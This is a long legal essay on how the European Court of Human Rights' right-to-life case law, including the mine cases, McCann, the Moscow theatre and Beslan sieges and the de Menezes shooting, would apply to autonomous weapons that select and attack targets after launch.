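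The villagers said that soldiers had laid the mines, while the Russian government blamed illegal armed groups. The Court did not decide who had laid them, because the authorities knew about the mines and that was enough to oblige them to protect the residents. It then examined whether they had taken three possible measures: locating and deactivating the mines, marking and sealing off the area, and warning the villagers comprehensively. Russia had made no organised effort to clear the mines from the forest. It did not even claim to have sealed off the area, which the Court considered incompatible with the duty to protect life, whatever else Russia had done. The warnings were too vague to help much. People knew the forest was mined, partly because their cattle kept dying, but they did not know where it was safe to walk.

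The Court suggested that a State "might" have met its duty without clearing the mines if it had sealed off the area and given proper warnings. ECHR Blog's *Caught in Minefield* (2008) treats these two measures as the minimum and clearance as a further factor that depends on the circumstances.

Eight years later the Court was more lenient. *Sarıhan v. Turkey* (2016) concerned a 12-year-old boy who was herding sheep in a minefield 150 metres from his village. A mine he was playing with exploded and severely injured his face, hands and chest. According to Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog on the Court's case law, the field had barbed wire and warning signs, and the mayor had regularly warned the villagers. Two soldiers manned a watch post, but they could not see the whole field and did not notice the boy go in. The inquiry into the accident recommended moving the post to overlook the whole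 field.

The Court held by five votes to two that there had been no violation. The majority reasoned that residents knew or should have known of the risk, and that a 12-year-old could understand it. The majority did not accept that a recommendation for better security proved the existing measures inadequate, because a State can always do more and human conduct is too unpredictable for complete protection.

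Musco Eklund's discussion of mines relies on Paşa and Albekov. Sarıhan is harder to reconcile with her argument, because it involved a weapon that went off by itself and guards with an incomplete view, and the Court did not require the State to give them a complete one. But it is limited evidence against a duty of supervision. A Chamber decided it over two dissents, and Strasbourg Observers criticised the majority for treating a child as an adult, noting that another child was seriously injured in the same minefield in 2006. The soldiers also could not have stopped a buried mine from going off from their watch post, and could only have shouted at the boy or fetched him.

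Other mine victims have won in Strasbourg only because their compensation claims took too long. Bianet's *Lost his legs to mine he recovers damages after 15 years* reports that Ercan Bozkurt's cart hit a mine near a Turkish gendarmerie station in 2000. In *Case of Ercan Bozkurt v. Turkey* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6, the right to a fair hearing within a reasonable time, so the judgment does not help define what a State must do about the mines themselves.

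### What keeping people out can replace

The mine cases give some idea of how far a State can rely on context control, which means limiting where, when, for how long and against what a weapon may operate. If a fence keeps everyone out, a mine behind it hurts nobody, so there is no force against a person to assess and a supervisor would add little. Strasbourg Observers argued that a State must make a minefield inaccessible to children through either an enclosure or constant surveillance. How well an enclosure works depends on the place. A State can seal off a small firing range for an afternoon, but it would struggle to seal off a forest where a whole village keeps its cattle.

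However, a fence only makes it less likely that the weapon will hit someone, and does not justify hitting a person who gets past it. According to the Virtuelles Museum zur Geschichte Mecklenburgs und Vorpommerns' *Model of the PPM-2 infantry mine*, East German soldiers enclosed and marked minefields on the inner German border from as early as 1961, and mines still killed or seriously injured people trying to escape. Someone who climbs a fence past a warning sign is trespassing, and Article 2 does not permit killing to prevent trespass. Musco Eklund similarly regards context control as a limit on the circumstances in which a State may deploy an autonomous weapon, and says that it does not settle whether the force is necessary and proportionate.

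Paşa is hard to reconcile with this argument. The mine that injured Erkan Erol worked as designed, but the Court examined the spacing of the wire and did not ask whether the explosion was necessary. If the Court took the same approach to autonomous weapons, a State might only have to prove that it had taken sensible precautions.

The likely explanation, though the Court has not put it this way, is that the boy's injury was an accident. The authorities had mined the land to protect the gendarmerie, not to stop a child herding sheep. On the inner German border, the devices killed the people they were meant to stop. An autonomous weapon could produce either kind of case. If a munition kills the sort of person its operators set it to find, the State would have to show that killing that person was absolutely necessary, and could not defend itself by showing that the perimeter was well guarded.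 If it kills a shepherd by mistake, the State could argue that the Court should look only at its precautions, as in Paşa. That argument might fail, because launching a munition to attack people looks much more like a use of force than failing to fence off a mine does.

### A ship's gun and a mine on pasture land

A Phalanx gun on a warship can fire, and a landmine can explode, without anyone approving it, but the gun is much less controversial. Musco Eklund thinks this is probably because such guns operate where civilians are unlikely to be present and mostly shoot at missiles. She cites no judgment about such a gun.

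For Article 2, the most important difference is what triggers each weapon. A mine reacts to weight or a pulled wire, which is no evidence that anybody is in danger. The gun reacts to an object flying fast towards the ship, which will usually kill members of the crew unless they destroy it. Defending them is a permitted aim, there is rarely time to try less force, and a missile has nobody on board. A well-chosen target profile can therefore cover part of a necessity assessment, which a fence around a minefield cannot. The crew can also switch the gun on when they expect an attack and off when they enter port, whereas a mine stays live for years, even after the threat has gone and children have started to use the field.

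The gun loses much of this advantage near a busy airport, where a fast object coming towards the ship may be a passenger plane. Detecting such an object is then no longer good evidence that the crew must fire. They would have to turn off the automatic mode or make sure that somebody could identify the object in time. A munition that searches a valley for people carrying rifles has the same problem from the start. A rifle is better evidence of danger than a footstep, but hunters and shepherds also carry rifles, and even a gunman may be walking away.

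## Planning, legal rules and training before a weapon is used

The people who send a munition into such a valley make their most important decisions before it takes off. They decide what counts as a target, how wide an area to search and how many mistakes they can accept. The Court reviews decisions like these separately from the shooting. It asks whether the authorities planned and controlled the operation so as to "minimise, to the greatest extent possible, recourse to lethal force". A State can fail this test even if the Court accepts the conduct of the person who fired.

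### The Gibraltar operation

The test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a Grand Chamber judgment about three members of the Provisional IRA, an armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland. By early 1988 the British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities knew that the IRA was planning an attack in Gibraltar, probably on the soldiers who changed the guard there every Tuesday. The British government sent soldiers from the SAS, an army special forces unit, to help the local police make arrests. Their written rules let them shoot only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was about to endanger life and there was no other way to prevent it.

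At a midnight briefing before 6 March, security officers told the soldiers to expect a car bomb and three attackers: Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage. The officers thought it unlikely that the group would first park an empty car to reserve a space. They expected the suspects to detonate the bomb by radio, and to try to do so if cornered. Police officers who attended also remembered hearing about timers, but the soldiers remembered only a "button job", which a suspect could set off with one press.

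That day Savage parked a white Renault near the parade area, and in the afternoon the other two walked across the border. All three looked at the car and then left it. A bomb-disposal adviser, who was not an expert in explosives or radio, inspected it from the outside for less than two minutes. He noticed a rusty aerial on a newish car and reported a "suspect car bomb", meaning that he could not rule one out. The soldiers understood that there was definitely a bomb. At 3.40 p.m. the police commissioner signed a form handing control to the army.

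Two soldiers caught up with McCann and Farrell on a busy street. McCann looked round and, by the soldiers' account, moved his hand suddenly across his body, while Farrell reached for her handbag. The soldiers shot them both. Seconds later two other soldiers shot Savage, who had spun round at the sound of the gunfire or the siren of a police car that happened to be passing. Sixteen bullets hit Savage, eight hit Farrell and five hit McCann. None of them had a weapon or a detonator, and the Renault contained no bomb. Two days later Spanish police found 64 kilograms of explosive, with timers attached, in another car in Marbella. The three had been planning an attack, but the soldiers' information about how they would carry it out was wrong in every important respect.

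### Ten votes to nine

An inquest jury in Gibraltar found the killings lawful. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the Court did, found no breach by eleven votes to six. The Grand Chamber also accepted the four soldiers' actions, because they honestly believed what their superiors had told them. But it held, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had breached Article 2 by the way it organised the operation.

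The majority first considered the decision not to stop the suspects at the border. The authorities had photographs of them, knew their aliases and had an arrest team nearby, but let them in to catch all three with enough evidence for a trial. The judges thought that the danger to the people of Gibraltar clearly outweighed the risk of a failed prosecution. Because the Court had already ruled out that the authorities knew there was no bomb, the majority concluded that the authorities had made "a serious miscalculation".

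The next criticism matters most for autonomous weapons. The judges accepted that each intelligence assessment had been a reasonable possibility, but objected that nobody had made enough allowance for the other possibilities. The parade was two days away, so the three might have come only to look around. Officers had passed their working hypotheses to the soldiers "as certainties, thereby making the use of lethal force almost unavoidable".

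The soldiers' training made this worse. They had learned that once they opened fire, they should keep firing until the suspect was dead. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that the authorities therefore had to take the greatest care over the information they gave to people "whose use of firearms automatically involved shooting to kill". It also criticised the shooting as a "reflex action" that lacked the caution expected of law enforcement in a democracy, and doubted whether the soldiers had been trained to consider wounding a suspect instead. It contrasted this with British police guidance, under which only the individual officer can decide whether to fire, based on the conditions at that moment.

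The nine dissenters, who included the Court's president, thought that the majority was judging with hindsight. They argued that planners had to assume the worst, and that a wounded suspect could still have pressed a button to detonate a bomb. In their view, the soldiers might well have arrested all three suspects without firing if a siren had not sounded by chance. They also argued that soldiers who heard "suspected bomb" would have had to act the same way as soldiers who heard "bomb". This is partly convincing, since even a modest chance of a car bomb in a town centre would alarm anyone who saw a suspect's hand move. But doubt about the bomb could have changed earlier decisions. Commanders could have stopped the suspects at the border in case the bomb was real, or given the soldiers a reason to hesitate by telling them that it might not exist.

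The British government was "deeply concerned". In a written answer in Hansard (1995), the official report of the British Parliament, it stressed that it had lost only on control and organisation. It had won on the wording of national law and most other points, and the judges refused to award damages because the three had been planning to plant a bomb.

### From a briefing to a target profile

Like an autonomous weapon, the soldiers in Gibraltar acted on other people's description of a threat, and when they saw what seemed to match it, they fired until the target was dead. A target profile is also a working hypothesis, because someone has decided that a certain outline or heat pattern means a gunman. Under *McCann*, a State would probably have to show that its planners had considered how the profile could be wrong and allowed for that in the mission. A munition with a warhead cannot shoot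 to wound, so the duty to take the greatest care over information seems to apply to it at least as strongly as to the soldiers.

Recognition software can treat a suspicion as a certainty, as happened when the bomb-disposal adviser's report of a "suspect car bomb" was taken to mean a bomb. The program typically produces a score for how well an object matches the profile, and engineers choose the score at which the weapon attacks. Above that threshold, the weapon treats a probable gunman exactly like a certain one. Engineers can raise the threshold, although the weapon will then miss more real gunmen, or have it refer doubtful cases to a person. The choice is a judgement about how much risk to put on innocent people, so it should not be left to a contractor's default setting.

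Test results are also of little use until the commander knows who is likely to be in the area. Suppose a program recognises 95 per cent of people carrying rifles in trials and mistakes 2 per cent of unarmed people for them. In a valley with 10 gunmen and 1,000 unarmed villagers, it would pick out nine or ten of the gunmen and about 20 villagers, so roughly two-thirds of its targets would be unarmed. In a compound with 10 gunmen and 20 unarmed people, a program with the same error rates would usually pick out no unarmed person. An allowance for sensor error therefore has to include limits on where and when the weapon may search, as well as the error rates measured in trials. It also has to cover conditions that the trials left out, such as snow or a crowd carrying farm tools. Even if the program identified every rifle correctly, that would not be enough to justify a killing under Article 2,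 because carrying a rifle does not by itself justify one.

### How much control the authorities had

*Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011) is the clearest example of the European Court of Human Rights varying its scrutiny with the authorities' control over events. In October 2002 more than 40 Chechen separatists took over 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and placed 18 suicide bombers among them. After three days, security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system and stormed the building. No bomb went off and most of the hostages survived, but well over 100 died. Russian experts blamed stress and existing illnesses. The Court found it "unthinkable" that these had killed so many people almost simultaneously, and held that the gas was the main cause of a large number of the deaths.

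The court nevertheless gave the authorities latitude over the decision to storm the theatre and use the gas. The hostage-taking had surprised the authorities, and they had no control inside the building. Russian law was vague about which weapons they could use, and they never revealed the gas's formula, but the judges accepted that an unforeseeable crisis might need a "tailor-made response". Officials had calculated the dose for an average person, although some of the hostages were old, young or ill. The judges said they could not assess the dose, but they found the gas proportionate because it left the hostages a high chance of survival, as long as rescuers treated them efficiently.

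The European Court of Human Rights examined the rescue much more closely and found against Russia. It applied the general principle that "the more predictable a hazard, the greater the obligation to protect against it". The authorities had about two days to prepare, controlled the streets outside and knew that many hostages might need treatment. But most medics learned only at the scene that gas had been used. The mass evacuation began at least an hour and twenty minutes after the gas was released. Rescuers laid many unconscious people on their backs, where they could choke, and one hospital received 213 patients in half an hour.

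Under this principle, an army that knows from trials that its munition confuses walking sticks with rifles at dusk has to do more to prevent such a mistake, because it can hardly claim to be surprised by one. Skipping the trials would not reduce its duty, since failing to look for obvious errors would itself be bad planning. If a commander had to launch a munition within minutes to stop a massacre, the State might receive the latitude that Russia had for the gas. That latitude would cover only the decisions made in those minutes, because armies buy such weapons years before they use them.

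### Command and the choice of weapon in Beslan

In September 2004 at least 32 attackers seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, with more than 1,100 people inside, about 800 of them children. On the third day there were explosions in the gymnasium, and the attackers shot at hostages who tried to escape. Security forces stormed the school with weapons that included flame-throwers, grenade launchers and a tank gun. More than 330 people died. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the forces had to intervene, but found breaches in both the command of the operation and the use of such weapons.

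Authorities in Moscow took about 30 hours to formally decide who would run the operation's headquarters. Sources disagreed on whether it had seven or thirteen members, and five members later testified that they had taken no part in its meetings. Nobody produced a record of its decisions. The special forces commander who decided which weapons to use may not have belonged to the headquarters. The Court saw "a void of formal responsibility" and held that the lack of clear lines of command had contributed to the deaths.

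An autonomous weapon could easily create the same kind of void. A manufacturer trains the software, a test centre certifies it, an intelligence unit supplies the profile, and a commander picks the area. Each may assume that another has considered whether the weapon can tell a hostage from a hostage-taker. To avoid this, a State would need to name the person who approves each choice and someone with authority over the whole mission.

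The European Court of Human Rights could not see how those who fired the weapons had made sure that there were no hostages in the rooms they were aiming at. Russian law did not regulate the choice of weapons in any detail and gave participants in anti-terrorist operations near-total immunity. According to the Court, national rules must oblige the security forces to reduce the risk of unnecessary harm and to "exclude the use of weapons and ammunition that carry unwarranted consequences". The Court did not define these consequences or list forbidden weapons. A munition whose user cannot say whom it will hit might well be excluded in a crowded school, though much less clearly on an empty road. The duty could also favour autonomy in some cases, because a small drone that reliably flies at an armed man in a window endangers fewer hostages than a tank shell.

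### Rules on paper

The duty to regulate force by law also applies to much smaller operations. In *Makaratzis v. Greece* (2004), a driver went through a red light near the American embassy in Athens and then through several police roadblocks. Officers chased the car and fired at it with revolvers, pistols and submachine guns, wounding the driver, who survived. The Grand Chamber accepted that the officers had reason to think he was dangerous, but found a breach of Article 2 because Greek law on police firearms was obsolete and gave them no clear guidance for peacetime. Lacking proper rules or instructions, many officers had joined in and fired largely as they saw fit. The European Court of Human Rights later used the *Makaratzis* standard in the Beslan case, stating that a State needs "adequate and effective safeguards against arbitrariness and abuse of force".

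*Giuliani and Gaggio v. Italy* (2011) shows that this duty has limits. During the G8 summit in Genoa in 2001, demonstrators attacked a jeep, and a young carabiniere inside it shot and killed Carlo Giuliani, who had picked up a fire extinguisher. The Grand Chamber found, by ten votes to seven, that Italy's rules on lethal force and the weapons it had issued did not breach the right to life, and it reached the same conclusion about the planning by the same margin. Italian law did not have to copy the phrase "absolutely necessary", and the organisers could not have predicted the sudden attack on one vehicle. In *Finogenov*, the European Court of Human Rights relied on *Giuliani* in holding that it judges the State as a whole and does not decide which planner was to blame. Bereaved families would therefore not have to identify the programmer whose error caused a death.

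Ordinary firearms rules would probably not be detailed enough for an autonomous weapon. They typically cover when an officer may shoot, but not who may approve a target profile, how long a weapon may search or what error rate is too high. An operator who had only those rules would be in much the same position as the Athens police. Even adequate rules are not enough on their own. In *McCann* the Court was satisfied with the soldiers' rules of engagement, which "carefully reflect" the substance of the Convention standard, but it still found that the operation breached Article 2.

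### National policies and the Council of Europe's AI convention

Musco Eklund counts national regulations among the elements of human control that the right to life calls for. European governments have mostly published policy statements rather than regulations, and these statements differ on the role people must have after launch.

The British Ministry of Defence announced in 2022 that it opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". How much involvement is appropriate depends on the weapon and the setting, so the ministry has not committed to real-time supervision in every case. The Dutch government was clearer in 2016, when it accepted its advisers' idea of control in the "wider loop", under which people exercise meaningful control by choosing the target criteria and deciding to deploy the weapon, even if nobody can stop the attack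 afterwards. In France, the defence ministry's ethics committee advised in 2021 against weapons that could rewrite their own operating rules and kill without a commander's assessment of the situation. It would accept weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders set limits on the mission.

None of these positions would protect a State by itself. A ministry can revise a policy at any time, and "context-appropriate" does not tell an operator when to hold fire. The Court would examine what binding orders the operators had received. The Dutch approach is the most open to challenge because it relies entirely on the quality of decisions made before launch, though it also gives the most candid account of weapons like the BONUS shell.

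The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, does little to fill the gap. Article 3 excludes matters relating to national defence. It also lets States leave out activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that they still respect international law, including human rights. The treaty in principle covers police use of AI, so it might apply to a police sentry gun unless the government claimed that national security was at stake. The exclusion does not affect Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Council of Europe's 1949 Statute also excludes national defence, but the Court still rules on the conduct of soldiers.

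### Training people to judge necessity

The European Court of Human Rights held in *Nachova* that states must train their agents to assess whether force is absolutely necessary. After Beslan, the Court listed better training for police, military and security personnel among the measures Russia could take to prevent similar violations. The SAS soldiers in Gibraltar were among the best-trained in the British army, but the Court's majority criticised what they had been trained to do.

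A State that taught drone crews only to launch quickly and hit their targets could face the same complaint. Operators of an autonomous weapon have to judge necessity in advance, about people they may never see, which is harder in some ways than deciding whether to fire at a man ten metres away. They would need to know which objects the software tends to confuse and in what weather it fails. Some of their exercises should have no suitable target, so that the right decision is to search a smaller area or not to launch. The duty concerns the training of the State's agents, so training software to recognise threats would not satisfy it. Nor would that training enable the software to judge whether police could instead arrest the suspect at home the next morning.

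### Whether good planning can replace supervision

*McCann* gives some support to governments that rely on control before launch. The four people watching the suspects in Gibraltar were a few metres away and free to hold fire, but they did not correct the planners' mistakes because they interpreted each movement in the light of the briefing. Better intelligence work would probably have saved more lives than another observer. *Finogenov* also supports these governments. The authorities could not recall the gas once it was in the ventilation system, yet the Court accepted its use and required them to prepare for its effects. However, that case involved an extreme emergency and a substance that was not meant to kill, and a rescue plan could not save the people hit by a warhead.

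Three passages in *McCann* support the other side. The European Court of Human Rights said that it must examine both whether the soldiers' force was strictly proportionate and whether the authorities had planned the operation properly. Both requirements must be met, so a careful plan cannot excuse force that was unnecessary when it was used. The Court also criticised "reflex action" and referred favourably to police guidance that leaves the final decision to the individual officer, which suggests that the judges wanted somebody to be thinking at the moment of firing. However, they were comparing two ways of training people and had no reason to consider a weapon that fires without a person making that decision.

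The third passage, from the Beslan judgment, is the closest the European Court of Human Rights came in these cases to the language of the autonomous weapons debate. The Court held that if the use of indiscriminate weapons near the hostages was unavoidable, it should have been "subject to strict supervision and control at all stages". This should not be read too broadly, because the judges meant that commanders should supervise the soldiers who chose and fired the weapons, and they were addressing only very destructive weapons used on a building full of captives. Nobody can supervise a tank shell in flight, and its flight is too short for anyone to learn anything new. But a loitering munition may be in the air for half an hour, and it would be odd to exclude the longest stage of an attack from "all stages".

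Planning can replace supervision only to the extent that the facts behind the plan stay true, which is easier to ensure for a BONUS shell than for a munition that circles above a village road. If planners know that the road is empty at six in the morning and that the market opens at seven, they can make the munition stop searching at half past six. If they want it to search for longer, a plan that allows for error needs some way to find out when people start to arrive.

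## Honest belief when a weapon fires after its operator has decided

If a munition kills someone who arrived after the plan had gone out of date, the State will probably say it made an honest mistake. The Court accepted this defence for the soldiers in Gibraltar, who wrongly believed that the people they shot were about to set off a bomb. It held that Article 2 can excuse a mistaken killing if the person who used force honestly believed it was necessary and perceived that belief, "for good reasons, to be valid at the time". The Court thought a stricter rule would place "an unrealistic burden" on officers and might lead to deaths, including their own.

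Even when an officer's belief is honest, the aim must be one that Article 2 permits, and the force must be proportionate to the danger the officer believed in. The rule does not protect those who planned the operation, which is why the United Kingdom still lost the Gibraltar case. With an autonomous weapon, the words "at the time" create a further problem, because the weapon may kill somebody fifteen minutes after the operator forms the belief.

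### The shooting of Jean Charles de Menezes

The leading judgment on the rule, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016), concerns a police operation after four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport network on 7 July 2005. Two weeks later another four bombs failed, and the police began looking for the men who had left them. Early on 22 July they learned that one suspect, Hussain Osman, might be living at 21 Scotia Road. A surveillance team was to watch the building while a specialist firearms team waited to stop anyone suspicious who came out. But nobody called out the firearms team in time, and it had not arrived at 9.33 a.m., when Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian who lived at number 17, left for work through the doorway the two flats shared.

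Surveillance officers followed him onto a bus. They first described him as "a good possible likeness" to Osman and a few minutes later as "not identical", and they recorded him as unidentified in every entry in their log. Those in the control room nevertheless seem to have believed that the officers had recognised Osman, and the leader of the firearms team remembered hearing over the radio that it was "definitely our man". At 9.59 someone asked the surveillance teams to put a percentage on the likelihood. They replied that this was impossible, but they thought he was the suspect.

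De Menezes, who had no connection with the bombs, walked calmly into Stockwell underground station at 10.03, wearing a thin denim jacket and carrying nothing. The firearms officers ran in two minutes later. Witnesses disagreed about what happened next, but he appears to have sat down on a train and stood up when a surveillance officer pointed him out. Two officers pushed him back into his seat and held him there, and two firearms officers shot him several times in the head.

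Prosecutors charged none of the officers, only the office of the police commissioner, as their employer. Patricia Armani Da Silva, a cousin of de Menezes, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the British authorities had not properly held anyone to account.

### Reasonableness as evidence of sincerity

Part of the complaint was about the English law of self-defence. The coroner had explained that an officer could rely on a sincere but mistaken belief "even if the mistake was unreasonable", and that reasonableness mattered only in deciding whether the officer had really held it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a British public body that intervened in the case, argued that this was too lenient because Article 2 requires officers to make reasonable attempts to find out the true facts before using lethal force.

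The Grand Chamber found no violation by 13 votes to four, according to *Armani da Silva v. the UK* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights' press release on the judgment. It explained that the Court assesses "good reasons" from the position of the person who used force, not that of a detached observer. Reasonableness is not a separate requirement, but the judges will find it hard to accept that someone sincerely held a belief for which they had very poor reasons. The Court had never found a violation where a person claiming self-defence honestly believed that force was necessary but lacked good reasons for thinking so. States had lost self-defence cases because the judges did not accept that the belief was honest, or because the force was wholly disproportionate.

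In this judgment, the Grand Chamber ruled only on the investigation, not on whether the shooting or the planning behind it had breached Article 2. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the Convention* notes that the test arose "in the context of procedural obligations". But the Court cited the same passage in *Pârvu v. Romania* (2022) when deciding whether a killing itself had breached Article 2, so the test probably applies to that question too.

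In *Bubbins v. the United Kingdom* (2005), where police shot a man in his flat after a two-hour siege, the Court explained its leniency by saying that it could not substitute its own judgement for that of an officer who had to "react in the heat of the moment". The officer who fired had very little time to decide, even though the police had had plenty of time to prepare.

### The argument from the time gap

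Musco Eklund argues that a State probably cannot use the honest belief defence when an autonomous weapon kills someone by mistake, because it would be difficult to say that a machine has an honest belief. The Court might instead consider what the operator or the military organisation believed, but they formed that belief before launch. She reads *Armani Da Silva* as requiring a belief that is reasonable in the circumstances at the relevant time, which she takes to be the time of the strike. If time passes between launch and strike, the earlier belief does not meet this requirement. She makes an exception if people can supervise the weapon and intervene, and understand its surroundings well enough to form a belief that is still valid when it strikes.

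As with *Streletz*, Cottier repeats her argument almost word for word in the memorandum, so the memorandum is not independent support. The draft resolution states more cautiously that human intervention while the weapon operates "may be necessary" to comply with the law. Cottier was also writing mainly about armed conflict and thought police use of these weapons needed a separate report, but the honest belief rule developed largely in policing cases.

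The claim that a machine has no belief is the easiest part to accept. Under *Armani Da Silva*, good reasons for firing matter because they help to show that a person was sincere. A recognition score of 97 per cent may be as good a reason as most officers ever have, but here there is no person whose sincerity it could support. The subjective test therefore gives the State very little help with a machine, although it is generous to police officers. If the Grand Chamber had adopted the objective test that the Equality and Human Rights Commission wanted, a State could have argued more easily that the software's output met it.

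Musco Eklund treats reasonableness as a condition that the operator's belief fails to meet, whereas the Court treats it mainly as evidence of sincerity. An operator who launched a munition after reading a careful intelligence report may have been sincere. But this operator believed only that whoever the weapon struck would be a gunman, and had no belief about the particular person who died. The officers at Stockwell, by contrast, were wrong about de Menezes but did believe that he was about to detonate a bomb. In *Nachova*, the Court required an assessment of the particular threat that a person poses, and a general prediction about future targets does not meet that requirement.

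### Whether activation can be the relevant time

A government could reply that the operator used force at launch, so that is the relevant time. The United States takes a similar view, according to Musco Eklund. The Grand Chamber's wording in *Armani Da Silva* gives this reply some support. The judges wrote of putting themselves in the position of "the person who used lethal force", and the operator is the only person who fits that description.

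The reply is harder to reconcile with the reason for the rule. The Court makes allowances for officers because they may die if they wait. An operator who sends a munition on a half-hour search is usually under much less pressure, and could often wait for better information or choose a weapon that sends back pictures. Suppose a police officer is sure that a gunman will leave a house in ten minutes, and he clamps a rifle to a post, aims it at the door, sets a timer and walks away. If the rifle shoots a neighbour instead, the Court is unlikely to excuse the officer just because his belief was sincere when he set the timer.

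British police figures also suggest that authorising force is different from believing it necessary. The government told the Court that police in England and Wales authorised firearms in about 11,000 to 20,000 operations a year from 2003 to 2013, while officers fired conventional firearms in three to nine incidents a year. Fewer than one authorisation in a thousand led to a shot, because officers still had to decide whether to fire once they saw the situation. Launching an autonomous weapon combines the decision to authorise force with the decision to fire. The comparison is imperfect, since a commander who sends a munition to find gunmen expects it to strike somebody, but it shows how much police forces rely on the officer's final decision at the scene.

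### Trusting the weapon's reliability

The State could arguably rely on the commander's belief that the weapon works. Officers may rely on information from other people, as the soldiers in Gibraltar did, and investigators took account of the briefings and orders given to the officers at Stockwell. Cottier, drawing on a study by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, accepts that people can have effective control over missiles that nobody can recall, because trained operators understand how those missiles behave and what their limits are.

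A commander can believe that a weapon is reliable without believing that a particular killing is necessary. Suppose trials show that 98 per cent of the people the weapon would attack really are about to kill someone. Before any one strike, the commander can sincerely expect it to be justified. Over 50 strikes, the commander should expect one wrongful death, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 64 per cent. When that death happens, it is hard to attribute it to a mistaken belief, because the commander expected errors of this kind and accepted the risk.

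A police chief knows that armed officers will occasionally shoot the wrong person. When that happens, the officer who fires has a belief about the victim, and the chief answers for training, rules and planning. Someone who sends an autonomous weapon on a search is in much the same position as the chief, but there is no officer who holds a belief about the victim. Good results in weapon trials would therefore help the State show that it prepared carefully, but they would not supply that belief.

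The position changes if a person sees the machine's output before the strike. Suppose the software identifies a man as carrying a rifle, and the operator looks at the picture, agrees and lets the weapon attack. If the rifle turns out to be an umbrella, the State can plead honest belief, even if the operator looked for only two seconds and the victim was no safer than with an unsupervised weapon. This uncomfortable result means that the defence is a poor measure of a weapon's safety. The Court could still find fault with the poor picture or the rushed procedure when it examined the planning.

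A supervisor who does not press the abort button may have studied the target and thought the strike necessary, or may have been looking at another screen. Musco Eklund's exception covers only someone who has formed a belief, so the State would need evidence of what the supervisor saw and thought.

### Mistake, malfunction or poor planning

A State that cannot plead an officer's mistake might call the death an equipment failure. That description would fit if a control surface snapped off and sent the munition into a house. But a munition that classifies a farmer as a gunman because the farmer's outline scored above the engineers' threshold has worked as designed, and its makers may even have known how often it would make such errors.

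The inquiry would continue even if the event were called an accident. The European Court of Human Rights requires national rules on policing to provide safeguards "even against avoidable accident". The draft resolution in Cottier's report would similarly require States to test these weapons in advance, to make sure that "error, malfunction or poor design" is unlikely to cause a breach of the law.

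In most cases, a machine's wrong identification is closest to a failure of planning. The Court has dealt with deaths and injuries that began with bad information. In *Trévalec v. Belgium* (2011), a special police unit shot a journalist without having been told that the authorities had allowed him to be there. The Court found the force unjustified.

In the European Court of Human Rights case *Pârvu v. Romania (Application no. 13326/18)*, one shot led to arguments about mistake, accident and planning. Plain-clothes police tried to arrest a driver they had mistaken for a fugitive wanted for murder and robbery, and an officer shot him in the head. Romania said that the gun had gone off accidentally. According to the Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal organisation, the Court had "serious doubts" about this and about whether the officer had honestly believed it was necessary to cock the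 gun. The judgment also raises serious concerns about the planning, because the police had time to prepare but acted on "unreliable information" about who was in the car. A government that blamed its software for a death could expect similar questions about why it relied on that software.

The British government's own argument in Armani Da Silva supports this approach. The government said that when a death results from failures in a whole system, it is unfair to blame those who happen to be "the last link in the chain". That is a good reason not to prosecute an officer who trusted a bad briefing. With an autonomous weapon, however, the last link is a machine. If no person at the end of the chain made the mistake, it is natural to look for the fault in the system that the State built around the weapon.

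### Whether the argument also condemns missiles

A long-range missile may take an hour to reach a building, and a bus full of passengers may park outside after 50 minutes. If a gap between decision and strike is enough to rule out the defence of honest belief, the person who launched the missile cannot rely on it either. Cottier remarks that people have used weapons without a live view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult.

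With a missile, a person has already picked the target and has a belief about it, though that belief may be out of date by the time of impact. The user of an autonomous munition on a long search has a belief that may also be out of date, but it was never about a particular person.

The argument nevertheless counts against some missiles, as its supporters should admit. If a State at peace fired a slow missile at a suspected gunman and nobody checked the target again for an hour, it would be odd to let the State rely on what the operator had believed at launch. States mostly use such missiles in war, where humanitarian law affects the analysis. Even there, the European Court of Human Rights criticised the firing of a missile at flight MH17 without any steps to verify the target. When a shell lands within a minute, the time between firing and impact will usually be too short to matter.

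### A launch at 14:00

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the arrangements around the weapon. In a country at peace, gunmen in a disused quarry are shooting at ambulances on a nearby road. Killing them is, by assumption, absolutely necessary, so the only issue is the mistake. The police have a munition that searches the quarry and attacks anyone who appears to be carrying a rifle.

- 14:00: The commander launches the munition. Scouts have reported that only the gunmen are in the quarry, and they are right.
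- 14:10: Three children enter by a path at the back. One of them is carrying a fishing rod.
- 14:17: The software mistakes the rod for a rifle, and the munition kills the child.

Suppose first that the munition has no data link. At 14:00, the commander's belief about who was in the quarry was honest, well founded and true. Ten minutes later it became false without the commander knowing. The mistake was the prediction that nobody else would enter before the search ended. To defend that prediction, the State would have to explain why it allowed such a long search, and whether it knew about the path and what time the local school closed. The State could not answer these questions about planning by showing that the commander was sincere.

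With a working link and an abort command, the operator has seven minutes to notice the children and stop the attack. If the operator studies the picture and sincerely mistakes a child for a gunman, the case resembles the Stockwell shooting and the State can plead honest belief. If the operator is busy with five other munitions and never looks, nobody forms a belief about the child, so the link does not help the State. A link that carries pictures but no abort command could make the State's position worse, because an operator who recognises the children at 14:10 and can only watch knows that the strike is unnecessary, and the State can hardly claim that its agent was mistaken.

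Now suppose that the munition has no link, but the police cleared the surrounding land at 13:30 and posted officers on every path until the search was over. The officers would probably have turned the children back. If a child still got in through a gap that nobody could reasonably have found, the State would have a much better case, because the commander had good reason to expect the quarry to stay clear. The Court might describe this as an honest belief or simply as careful planning. Musco Eklund notes that, by contrast, the Court has criticised Russian forces for dropping aviation bombs on a populated area without first evacuating civilians.

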